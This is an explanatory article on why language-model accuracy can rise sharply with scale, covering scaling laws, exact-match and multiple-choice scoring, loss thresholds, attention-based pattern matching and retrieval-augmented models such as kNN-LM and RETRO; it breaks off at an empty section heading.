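# How pattern matching and training coverage can make language-model accuracy rise sharply with scale

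## What a sharp rise in accuracy is and what could cause it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. In a series of increasingly large models, accuracy on some tasks stays near chance for several sizes and then climbs to a high level over a small range of scale. Much of the research literature calls the result of this sharp rise an emergent ability. Some researchers think the rise happens because scale gives a model abilities that smaller models lack altogether. Others attribute it to how people score answers, what the training text contains, or how well a question fits patterns the model has already learned.

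### Tokens, training and tests

A language model handles text as tokens, short units that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction at each position in a very large body of text with the actual next token. It then adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers inside the network, to make that token slightly more probable. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters.

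"Scale" can mean the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D), or the computation used in training (C), measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For standard models, C is roughly 6 × N × D. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs. Two models can match in one of these quantities and differ in the others, so it matters which one is meant. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared two DeepMind models trained with about the same computation: Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, despite having fewer parameters.

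Loss measures how badly the model predicts. The penalty at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.69 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The loss is the average of these penalties over a text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a stated scoring rule, and accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right under that rule. Guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options and close to 0% on questions where the model has to write out a number. The questions are supposed to be held out, meaning that they did not appear in the training text, but this is hard to guarantee when that text comes from the open web.

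Prompting a model that only continues text means phrasing a question as text for it to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of requesting a translation with an unfinished sentence that begins "The Swahili translation of". In few-shot prompting, the prompt also includes a few solved examples before the real question. Prompting changes only the input, not the model's parameters.

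### Loss falls smoothly, accuracy often does not

As models grow, loss usually falls along a predictable curve. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, described the shape as a "power-law plus constant" and found it for images, video and mathematical problems as well. For language models, Hoffmann's group wrote it as

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

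E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It stays above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "she opened the". The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text and training steps.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were inaccurate because their fitting procedure stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, using ten times as many parameters reduces the parameter term to about 45% of its original value, and halving the term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters.

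The GPT-3 series makes a good worked case, since OpenAI trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens. Only the parameter term then varies:

| Parameters | Parameter term | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.326 | 2.275 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.184 | 2.134 |
| 13 billion | 0.146 | 2.096 |
| 175 billion | 0.059 | 2.009 |

The constants come from DeepMind's models and text, so the loss levels are only illustrative for GPT-3, but the shape of the curve is what matters here. The loss drops by less than 2% between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and that step doesn't look unusual.

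The formula has limits. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) restricts the power law to a middle range, between a plateau where the model has seen too little data to do more than guess and a floor where the only loss left comes from the unpredictable part of the text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's forecasts get worse the further one extrapolates in computation. Still, it is fair to describe loss as smooth and roughly predictable.

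Accuracy on many tasks does not improve steadily with scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that small and medium models score close to chance on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), so accuracy barely distinguishes them. The loss on the text of the correct answer does distinguish them, and it tracks the general loss closely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that people who forecast accuracy from loss commonly assume an S-shaped curve, which starts at chance, climbs, and levels off at a ceiling. Such a curve assumes that loss determines accuracy, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points to earlier work in which models with identical loss differed substantially on tasks.

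Accuracy on a task can jump while the loss falls smoothly, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one training token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses blindly among ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens. If it learns to add and that loss falls to 0.1, the average over the whole text falls by about 0.00002, too little to see on a plot. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) summarises a stronger hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues, in which a model learns many small skills, each abruptly, and the resulting small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve. On this view, a smooth loss curve is not evidence that the model learns each skill gradually.

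### The 2022 definition of an emergent ability

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) popularized the term "emergent ability" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In few-shot prompting, this means that performance stays at chance up to a certain scale and then rises well above chance. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the performance curve of the smaller models.

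One of their examples is an arithmetic task from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. It mixes addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers with multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs). Accuracy in Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion parameters (10^23 FLOPs). The table above shows the GPT-3 jump, from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters with the amount of text unchanged.

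Another example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with around 10 billion parameters, trained with around 10^22 FLOPs, did no better than guessing. The largest models in each series, with 70 to 280 billion parameters and 3 to 5 × 10^23 training FLOPs, did far better; the largest Chinchilla model averaged 67.5%.

These two cases are less alike than they look on a plot. The arithmetic results include a GPT-3 model just below the jump, half the size of the one just above it. The Chinchilla series that Wei and colleagues plotted has no model between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the larger model was trained with roughly 66 times as much computation and on several times as much text. Two points aren't enough to tell whether accuracy on MMLU rose sharply somewhere inside that gap or climbed steadily across it.

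The scale at which accuracy rises above chance is not a fixed property of a task, as the 2022 paper states explicitly. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion stayed near chance, while Google's later PaLM model scored above chance with 62 billion parameters and less training computation than either. Possible reasons are PaLM's better training text, which had more code and more languages, and its different way of splitting numbers into tokens, but nobody has tested each difference separately. On many other BIG-Bench tasks, accuracy improved with model size without a threshold.

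The paper also looked at loss on six of its emergent tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling at scales where accuracy was still flat. On the three multiple-choice tasks among them, the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together at first, then diverged at about the scale where accuracy rose sharply. So the smaller models were improving in some sense. Wei's group still called the tasks "emergent" because the falling loss did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would jump.

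*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition and also presents the objection that the choice of metric creates the jump.

### Three questions that people run together

The 2022 definition is about a curve. Readers often take it to be about something more, and much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one:

- Is the curve sharp?
- What changes inside the model?
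- Is the result a new ability?

What counts as a sharp rise in accuracy depends on choices that people make. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines an "ability" for this purpose as an average score, and the definition specifies the series of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule. Changing any of the three may change the shape of the curve, even if no individual model changes.

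GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose sharply with scale, but the accuracy curve doesn't show what changed between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The curve is consistent with the larger model having a procedure for carrying digits that the smaller one lacked. It is also consistent with both models working in much the same way, with the larger one somewhat more reliable on each digit.

A model can also change abruptly while its overall loss curve stays smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model only on sums of two three-digit numbers. They tracked the loss on individual examples, then split each example's loss by the directions in which the parameters were moving. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves picked out the position of the digit (units, tens, hundreds). Grouping them by the split curves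 also picked out carrying, which the ordinary curves had hidden. The overall curve stayed smooth because many abrupt changes, at different times, had averaged out.

Whether that model gained a new ability when it learned to carry depends on the standard. It was trained only on three-digit sums, so in one sense it learned what its training examples contained. Under a stricter standard, an ability would be new only if neither stored answers nor swaps of known parts could explain the model's success. A sudden internal change does not by itself meet that standard, and an ability that does meet it could still arrive gradually.

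The carrying result is about a single model during training, while the GPT-3 result compares finished models of different sizes. Zhao and Ren stress this distinction when discussing grokking, the delay that sometimes occurs between a model fitting its training examples and succeeding on new ones. An abrupt change during training shows that abrupt learning is possible, but using it to explain a jump between two sizes requires a separate argument, for example that the smaller model never reaches the change or reaches it only in some runs.

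### Candidate causes

Several explanations have been proposed, and more than one can be true at once. Zhao makes this point about two of them: a model might slowly learn the parts of a skill and combine them into a new internal mechanism, and then be graded on a pass/fail test that detects only the end of the process. A longer list of explanations follows.

- The scoring rule may give no credit until an answer is entirely right, so that steady improvement looks like a jump.
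- A larger model may match questions to learned patterns more precisely, and its answer flips from wrong to right once the correct pattern outscores its strongest competitor.
- More training text may reveal which parts of an input are interchangeable, until swaps of such parts connect most test questions to examples the model has seen.
- A larger training text may mention the relevant facts and methods often enough for the model to learn them.
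- A model with more parameters may have room to store rare facts that a smaller one has to drop.
- The model may abruptly learn an attention pattern, that is, which earlier tokens to draw on at each position, and a whole task may depend on it.
- The task may require several separate skills at once, and accuracy stays low until the weakest of them is good enough.
- The training text may contain close relatives of the test questions, in different words, and a larger text or a larger model makes more of them available.
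- Scale may produce a new ability in the strict sense, one that stored answers and swaps of known parts cannot account for.

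## How the scoring rule can produce a jump

Two common scoring rules give no partial credit. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the target. Multiple-choice grading gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Models can therefore improve across several sizes while their accuracy stays flat. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such scoring rules are enough to produce the published sharp rises in accuracy, without any sudden change in the models themselves.

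### The argument, premise by premise

1. Within a series of models, the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. As an illustration they use a power law, loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative.
2. The probability of getting a token right, p = exp(−loss), therefore rises smoothly as well.
3. An answer of L tokens counts only if all L tokens are right. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, accuracy is about p^L.
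4. For a long answer, p^L stays close to zero until p is fairly high, and then climbs quickly.
5. Researchers usually plot only a few model sizes and test each on a limited number of questions. Very low accuracies then look like zero, and the climb looks like a jump.

The same models look different under a rule that gives partial credit. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the target. Its average is about L × (1 − p), so it improves in proportion to p. For a ten-token answer:

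| Success per token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Accuracy under exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model in the top row gets about one answer in a thousand right. On a test of 100 questions it would score zero about nine times out of ten, and a reader of the plot would conclude that it can't do the task at all. The 2023 Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

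### When tokens do not succeed independently

The formula p^L assumes that the tokens of an answer succeed independently and at the same rate. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are false and use the formula as an approximation. The error can be large in either direction.

Suppose a model gets 80% of the tokens right in ten-token answers because it solves 80% of the questions perfectly and gets every token wrong on the rest. Its exact-match accuracy is also 80%, not the 11% it would be if token errors were independent. Now suppose a model always gets nine of the ten tokens right and always misses the same one, perhaps a digit that depends on a carry. It gets 90% of the tokens right, but its accuracy is zero. If a slightly larger model also gets that digit right, accuracy goes from 0 to 100% while the share of correct tokens only goes from 90% to 100%. The model does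 change suddenly in this case, and exact match makes the change look bigger.

If a model gets 90% of tokens right, its accuracy on ten-token answers can be anywhere from 0 to 90%. If it gets 99% right, its accuracy must be between 90% and 99%. So the assumption that token errors are independent matters most in the middle of the rise in accuracy, which is also where people look for jumps.

### How steep the formula can be

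The power law also limits how steep the rise can get. A longer answer multiplies the loss by a larger L, which has the same effect as a larger c. On the usual logarithmic axis, this moves the accuracy curve towards bigger models without changing its shape, so the steepness depends only on α.

Besiroglu and colleagues put the exponent for the general loss at about 0.35. If the loss on the answer tokens fell at that rate, accuracy would not rise sharply. Going from 11% to 35% in the table would take about nine times as many parameters, and going from 35% to 90% would take more than 800 times as many again. For accuracy to go from 1% to 35% when the number of parameters doubles, the loss on the answer tokens has to fall by a factor of more than four, but doubling the parameters reduces the parameter term of the general loss by only about a fifth.

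Exact match can therefore turn an improvement into a jump only if the improvement is already fast. This doesn't refute the scoring-rule explanation, because the loss on one task's tokens doesn't have to follow the general exponent. But that explanation doesn't account for why the loss on those tokens falls so fast.

### Tests on arithmetic and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models that the public could query in early 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Exact-match accuracy on four- and five-digit answers rose sharply with model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly.

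They also generated more test questions while still scoring by exact match. With the larger test, every model scored above chance, including the smallest, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

The larger test is stronger evidence than the edit-distance result because it removes the apparent zero without changing the scoring rule. Edit distance can give partial credit to a model that can only estimate. Such a model might answer 8,700 to 4,812 + 3,921, which gets two of the four digits of 8,733 right without adding anything. Smooth partial credit is therefore compatible with a small model that cannot add. The four model sizes tested also did not include 13 billion parameters, the size at which Wei and colleagues reported the jump in arithmetic.

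For most other model series, the researchers had only published scores. They reasoned that if a jump comes from the model, it should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. To look for jumps, they used an index that divides the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. It found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, jumps appeared under 4 metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grading and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage is hard to interpret, because it would also be high if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. The researchers also warn that some jumps could appear by chance, since BIG-Bench has roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model series, which give 88,000 combinations.

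Scoring the same task in two ways is more informative. Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump on some tasks under multiple-choice grading, but the jumps disappeared when researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score. This score subtracts the probability the model gave each option from the ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others) and adds up the squares of the differences, so a lower score is better.

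The researchers could also produce jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images rebuilt to within a fixed error, the count rose sharply at a certain network size. This shows that a threshold in the scoring is enough to produce a jump, but not that every jump comes from one. The researchers explicitly avoid claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

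### Thresholds that survive a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by plotting performance against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them roughly every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

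Across 12 test sets, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, accuracy rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on these four.

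Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option, relative to the other options, stayed flat while the loss was above the threshold and rose once the loss fell below it. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but they argue that this early improvement isn't progress on the task. On four-option questions, a model that ignores the question averages 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on option A, and 0.75 if it gives each option a quarter. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by no longer favouring one letter. Only a score below 0.75 indicates any knowledge of the answers, and models reached that only after the loss had passed the threshold.

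They make the same objection to the LaMDA result. The four tasks in that comparison had 2, 2, 4 and 5 options. Assuming that Schaeffer's group divided the Brier score by the number of options, pure guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model does better than guessing, so most of the smooth curve describes models that are no better than chance.

I find no good answer to this objection in the 2023 paper's own evidence for multiple-choice tasks.

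Du's team did not, however, apply a continuous score to GSM8K, where the model writes out several steps of reasoning and only the final answer counts, so the all-or-nothing rule could still account for that threshold. Accuracy climbs gradually past the threshold, so the curve bends more than it jumps. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer, because losses on different training texts are not comparable.

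Other researchers have also found sharp rises under continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) link the rises they found to differences between random seeds. Some jumps are visible in the validation loss itself.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

The relative probability of the correct option can stay flat while the model gets better at predicting text, because the wrong options become more probable too. A larger model predicts better what an answer to a chemistry question looks like, and this raises the probability of every plausible option.

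Suppose that three successively larger models assign probabilities of 1%, 4% and 12% to the correct option as a continuation of the question, and 2%, 5% and 10% to the most likely wrong option. The probability of the correct option rises with each increase in model size, but only the largest model chooses it.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this reduces predictability. For five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, it calculated how closely the score on each question followed training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When the correct answer's probability was divided by the total probability of the available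 options, only 40% did. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score did not restore them, because it also depends on the wrong options.

The probability a model assigns to the correct option often doesn't determine whether it answers correctly. If that probability is 0.4, the model is right when three wrong options have 0.2 each, but wrong when one wrong option has the remaining 0.6. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel this out, because moving probability between two wrong options affects accuracy only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one. Forecasting accuracy would require a separate forecast for each wrong option on each question, and the probabilities of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one.

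The loss on correct answers can fall smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues expect, while the model remains unable to tell right options from wrong ones, as Du and colleagues found. This resolves part of the disagreement between the two groups. Wei and colleagues had observed the same pattern in 2022.

### Predicting task accuracy from loss

Researchers have had mixed success forecasting accuracy from loss, though they should be able to do so if a smooth loss and a known scoring rule fully explained accuracy. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related accuracy to loss. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) closely fitted a linear trend after a simple transformation, such as taking the exponential of the loss.

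Sudden breakthroughs are only one of the five groups into which Lourie and colleagues sort the other 61%. In the other four, accuracy falls with scale, changes direction, is too noisy to fit, or shows no trend. The classification also depends on the experimental set-up. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in the number of answer options and in other ways. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39% figure therefore applies to one collection of experiments, not to language models in general.

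Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by predicting accuracy directly from training computation C, without using loss. Their formula is −ln(accuracy) = A / C^α, with A and α fitted for each benchmark and multiple-choice accuracy rescaled so that chance counts as zero. This is the exact-match formula with computation in place of parameters. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and on GSM8K it was 5.6. However, they excluded every run that scored less than five points above chance from the fit, because those results were too noisy. The formula therefore forecasts how accuracy rises once a model is above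 chance level, but the dispute is mostly about when that rise begins.

Work from 2026 distinguishes between using loss to compare models and forecasting what they will be able to do. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* plots average task performance against validation loss and finds that runs with different sizes and training strategies fall on a single curve. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) reports that a simple function of loss accounts for 84% to nearly 100% of the variation in accuracy on six English tasks. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) go further, adopting the working assumption that models with the same training text and the same loss have the same capabilities, even where nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. Du's results fit this assumption well, because two models can reach a threshold at the same loss even if nobody knew in advance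 where the threshold was.

Forecasts of accuracy from average loss are still fairly poor. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tested S-shaped curves that predict accuracy from average loss. Even when given the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have, the curves were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points over 66 tasks. A neural network that used the loss on individual tokens and the early accuracy scores cut the error to 1.99 points. The curves' error was about four times as large on model families outside the training data as on new seeds of familiar models.

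*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a similar gain from looking at more relevant tokens. The researchers measured how well a model predicts each token of a worked solution written by an expert. They used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps. The average error over ten benchmarks was 5.9 points with general loss and 2.4 points with the worked solutions. General loss did better on the easier ARC questions, where its error was 0.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the worked solutions.

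### Which jumps the scoring rule explains

The scoring rule explains a sharp rise well when the answer is long, only an exact match counts as correct, and a larger test shows that the small models' accuracy was above zero all along. GPT-3's arithmetic on four- and five-digit answers meets these conditions, but the scoring rule does not explain why accuracy on individual digits improved as fast as it did.

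The scoring rule does not explain the thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval. On these benchmarks, even a continuous score stays at chance level until the loss falls to a certain value, so the models' ability to tell right options from wrong ones begins to improve at that loss.

For some tasks, the jump is partly due to scoring but still matters in practice. Windows on Theory points out that a long chain of reasoning can fail at any step, and that people often don't know how to break a task into steps before someone has solved it. A program that fails to run or a proof with a gap may be of little use, however many of its tokens are right. Such tasks may have no partial-credit score available in advance, and nobody could use a smooth forecast of the loss to predict which problems the next model will solve.

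## Answering by the closest stored pattern

The scoring rule doesn't explain the thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval, so how the models reach their answers probably changes there. One possible explanation is retrieval-like matching, in which a model answers from the stored examples or associations most similar to the question. A slightly better match could then turn a wrong answer into a right one.

A model's training text might include many sentences about Bizet, Seville and *Carmen*, but not the question "Which opera by Bizet is set in Seville?" If the model answers correctly because the question resembles those sentences, it is using retrieval-like matching. Verbatim recall is narrower because the model reproduces a passage word for word, such as the opening of *Hamlet*. Matching uses only what is stored in the model's own parameters, whereas in an external database search, a separate program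 finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

A similarity-weighted blend is an average over many stored examples that gives more weight to the more similar ones. When one example has nearly all the weight, the blend is nearly the same as answering from that example alone.

### Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval"

Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that language models are good at "universal approximate retrieval". They rebuild a continuation word by word from learned probabilities, whereas a database returns exactly the record it stored. A language model therefore isn't guaranteed to reproduce a complete answer, even one that was in its training text. In his view, this mixing of remembered pieces explains both the models' apparent creativity and the facts they make up.

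He accepts that a model can answer reasoning problems correctly from memory and patterns, but he denies that it reasons from first principles or searches for a plan. He recommends using models to propose ideas that a separate program then checks.

His group tested this on Blocks World, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a required order. Accuracy improved somewhat from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which reached 30%. To find out whether GPT-4 was planning or retrieving from a larger body of text, the group disguised the names of the actions and objects without changing the logic of the puzzles. GPT-4's accuracy fell steeply, while ordinary planning programs still solved the puzzles easily.

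GPT-4's success depended on familiar words, as the retrieval view predicts. But a model that plans, using the meanings of words to keep track of its steps, would also do worse on disguised puzzles. The retrieval view is also hard to refute. Kambhampati writes that if extra training on solved planning problems improved the results, it would only turn planning into retrieval.

Models have also changed a lot since GPT-4. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) report that Claude Opus 5.5 generated the first version of a proof of one of their theorems, which they then worked through and checked. Because the theorem was new, the model can't have retrieved the whole proof, but it could have retrieved the parts, since the proof builds on another group's approach to a related problem. But if retrieval includes any recombination of parts, the theory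 is little help in predicting which problems a model will fail to solve.

### Queries, keys and weights

Attention gives matching an exact form. It is the operation by which transformers, the networks behind most current language models, draw on other tokens. It has five steps:

1. The network turns the current position into a list of numbers, the query q.
2. Each item it could draw on has a key k_i, for comparison with the query, and a value v_i, the content to pass on.
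3. The score of an item is s_i = q · k_i, the sum of the products of matching entries. Transformers usually divide this by the square root of the length of the lists.
4. The softmax formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).
5. The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_i w_i v_i.

For example, suppose the query is (2, 1) and the keys are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 1). Without the division in step 3, the scores are 7, 4 and −1, and the weights are about 95%, 5% and 0.03%. The output is a blend, but almost all of it comes from the first item. Training sometimes produces useful queries and keys abruptly, but the arithmetic is the same however they form.

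With many competitors, the right pattern needs a larger advantage. Suppose that one right pattern faces 1,000 competitors with equal scores, and that its own score is higher by Δ. Its weight is then exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + 1,000):

| Score advantage Δ | Weight of the right pattern |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 9 | 89% |

These numbers are illustrative. The weight reaches one half when Δ equals the natural logarithm of the number of competitors, which is about 6.9 for a thousand competitors and 13.8 for a million. Going from a thousand competitors to a million therefore only doubles the advantage needed.

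A weight of 13% can still be enough for the right answer. If the 1,000 competitors all point to different answers, each of those answers has a weight of less than 0.1%, so the right answer has by far the most weight. If they all point to the same wrong answer, that answer has 87% of the weight, and the right one has more only when Δ exceeds 6.9. Matching is therefore hardest when the training text contains a common wrong association.

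### From match margins to accuracy

A question's match margin is the score of the right learned pattern minus the highest score among the other patterns. In the simplest case, the model answers correctly when the margin is positive, so accuracy is the share of questions with a positive margin.

Margins differ from question to question. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, accuracy is Φ(m/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The same improvement in the average margin can have very different effects:

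| Mean margin m | Accuracy if s = 1 | Accuracy if s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 31% |
| −1 | 16% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 60% |
| 2 | 98% | 69% |

These figures are also illustrative, not measured. With a small spread, most answers change from wrong to right at about the same time. With a large spread, some change much earlier than others. The spread is probably small for a uniform set of questions, such as three-digit sums, and larger for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

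The calculation doesn't determine how quickly the margin m changes with scale, and the scoring-rule explanation has the same limitation. If each doubling of the parameter count added 1 to the margin, the rise from 2% to 98% in the middle column would take 16 times as many parameters. If each tenfold increase added 1, the same rise would take 10,000 times as many.

Multiple-choice tests raise a second difficulty. On a four-option test, chance (25%) corresponds to m/s of about −0.67, where the curve is already close to its steepest, so any increase in m would immediately raise accuracy. A steadily growing margin can explain a long flat stretch near zero on questions with open answers, but not one at 25%, as on MMLU. For accuracy to stay flat at 25%, the margin would have to stay constant until the loss reaches the threshold.

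### Adding a searchable memory

Researchers can attach an explicit memory to a trained model and vary the stored examples while keeping the parameters the same. This is easier than improving the matching inside an ordinary model, which is hard to do without changing everything else about it.

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, did this with a nearest-neighbour language model. They ran a trained model over a text and saved two things at every position: the model's internal representation of the preceding words (the key) and the word that came next (the value). To predict the next word after a new context x, the system computes the representation f(x), finds the 1,024 closest keys and applies a softmax to their negative distances:

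p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(k_i, f(x))), summed over the neighbours whose next word is y

It then mixes the result with the ordinary model's prediction:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

The mixing weight λ was 0.25 in the main experiment.

The same formula can put nearly all the weight on one neighbour or spread it over several. One test passage described a New Zealand rugby team's tour and broke off after "a significant impact on the". The actual next word was "development". One neighbour, a sentence about the captain of that same tour, had a weight of 0.998, and the next one listed had 0.00012. That ratio corresponds to a score advantage of about 9. Another passage broke off after "Bizet's", and several neighbours shared the weight. Those that continued with *Carmen* had a total of 0.624, and the highest-weighted neighbour with a different continuation, "opera", had 0.094.

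Khandelwal's group measured the gains in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the memory reduced a 247-million-parameter model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the memory contained only the model's own training text. In another experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on about 3 billion tokens had a perplexity of 15.17. Adding a memory of the 3 billion tokens to the first model lowered its perplexity to 13.73, so looking up the extra text worked better than training on it.

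Storing every training example was of little use unless a new context could be matched to the right one. Replacing the learned representations with a model that matches short exact word sequences gained only about 0.2 points. The researchers also trained a network until it had memorized the whole training set, then mixed its predictions with the original model's. That gained 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the nearest-neighbour memory on the same validation text.

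None of this shows that an ordinary language model works like a nearest-neighbour search. In the rugby example, the ordinary model gave "development" a probability of only 0.124. Its internal representation was good enough to single out the relevant sentence, but its own prediction didn't make full use of that match.

DeepMind's RETRO applied the idea to far more text, with a database of 1.75 trillion tokens at test time. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, split text into chunks of 64 tokens and used a separate, fixed network to find similar chunks in the database. The language model then attends to those chunks and to the text that followed them. Because the model processes the retrieved text in its own layers, it can do more with that text than average over possible next words.

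For models with 150 million to 7 billion parameters, retrieval improved language modelling about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, was 45.5% with retrieval and 30.4% for a similar model without it. Retrieval brought no gain on the mathematics part of a broad test collection. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that the passages retrieved for those problems were unhelpful, because of what the database contained or how well the search worked.

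Some of RETRO's gains came from copying test text that was also in the database. The researchers therefore looked separately at chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their closest match. Retrieval still helped on these chunks, although this filter doesn't catch paraphrases.

### Facts and multi-step reasoning

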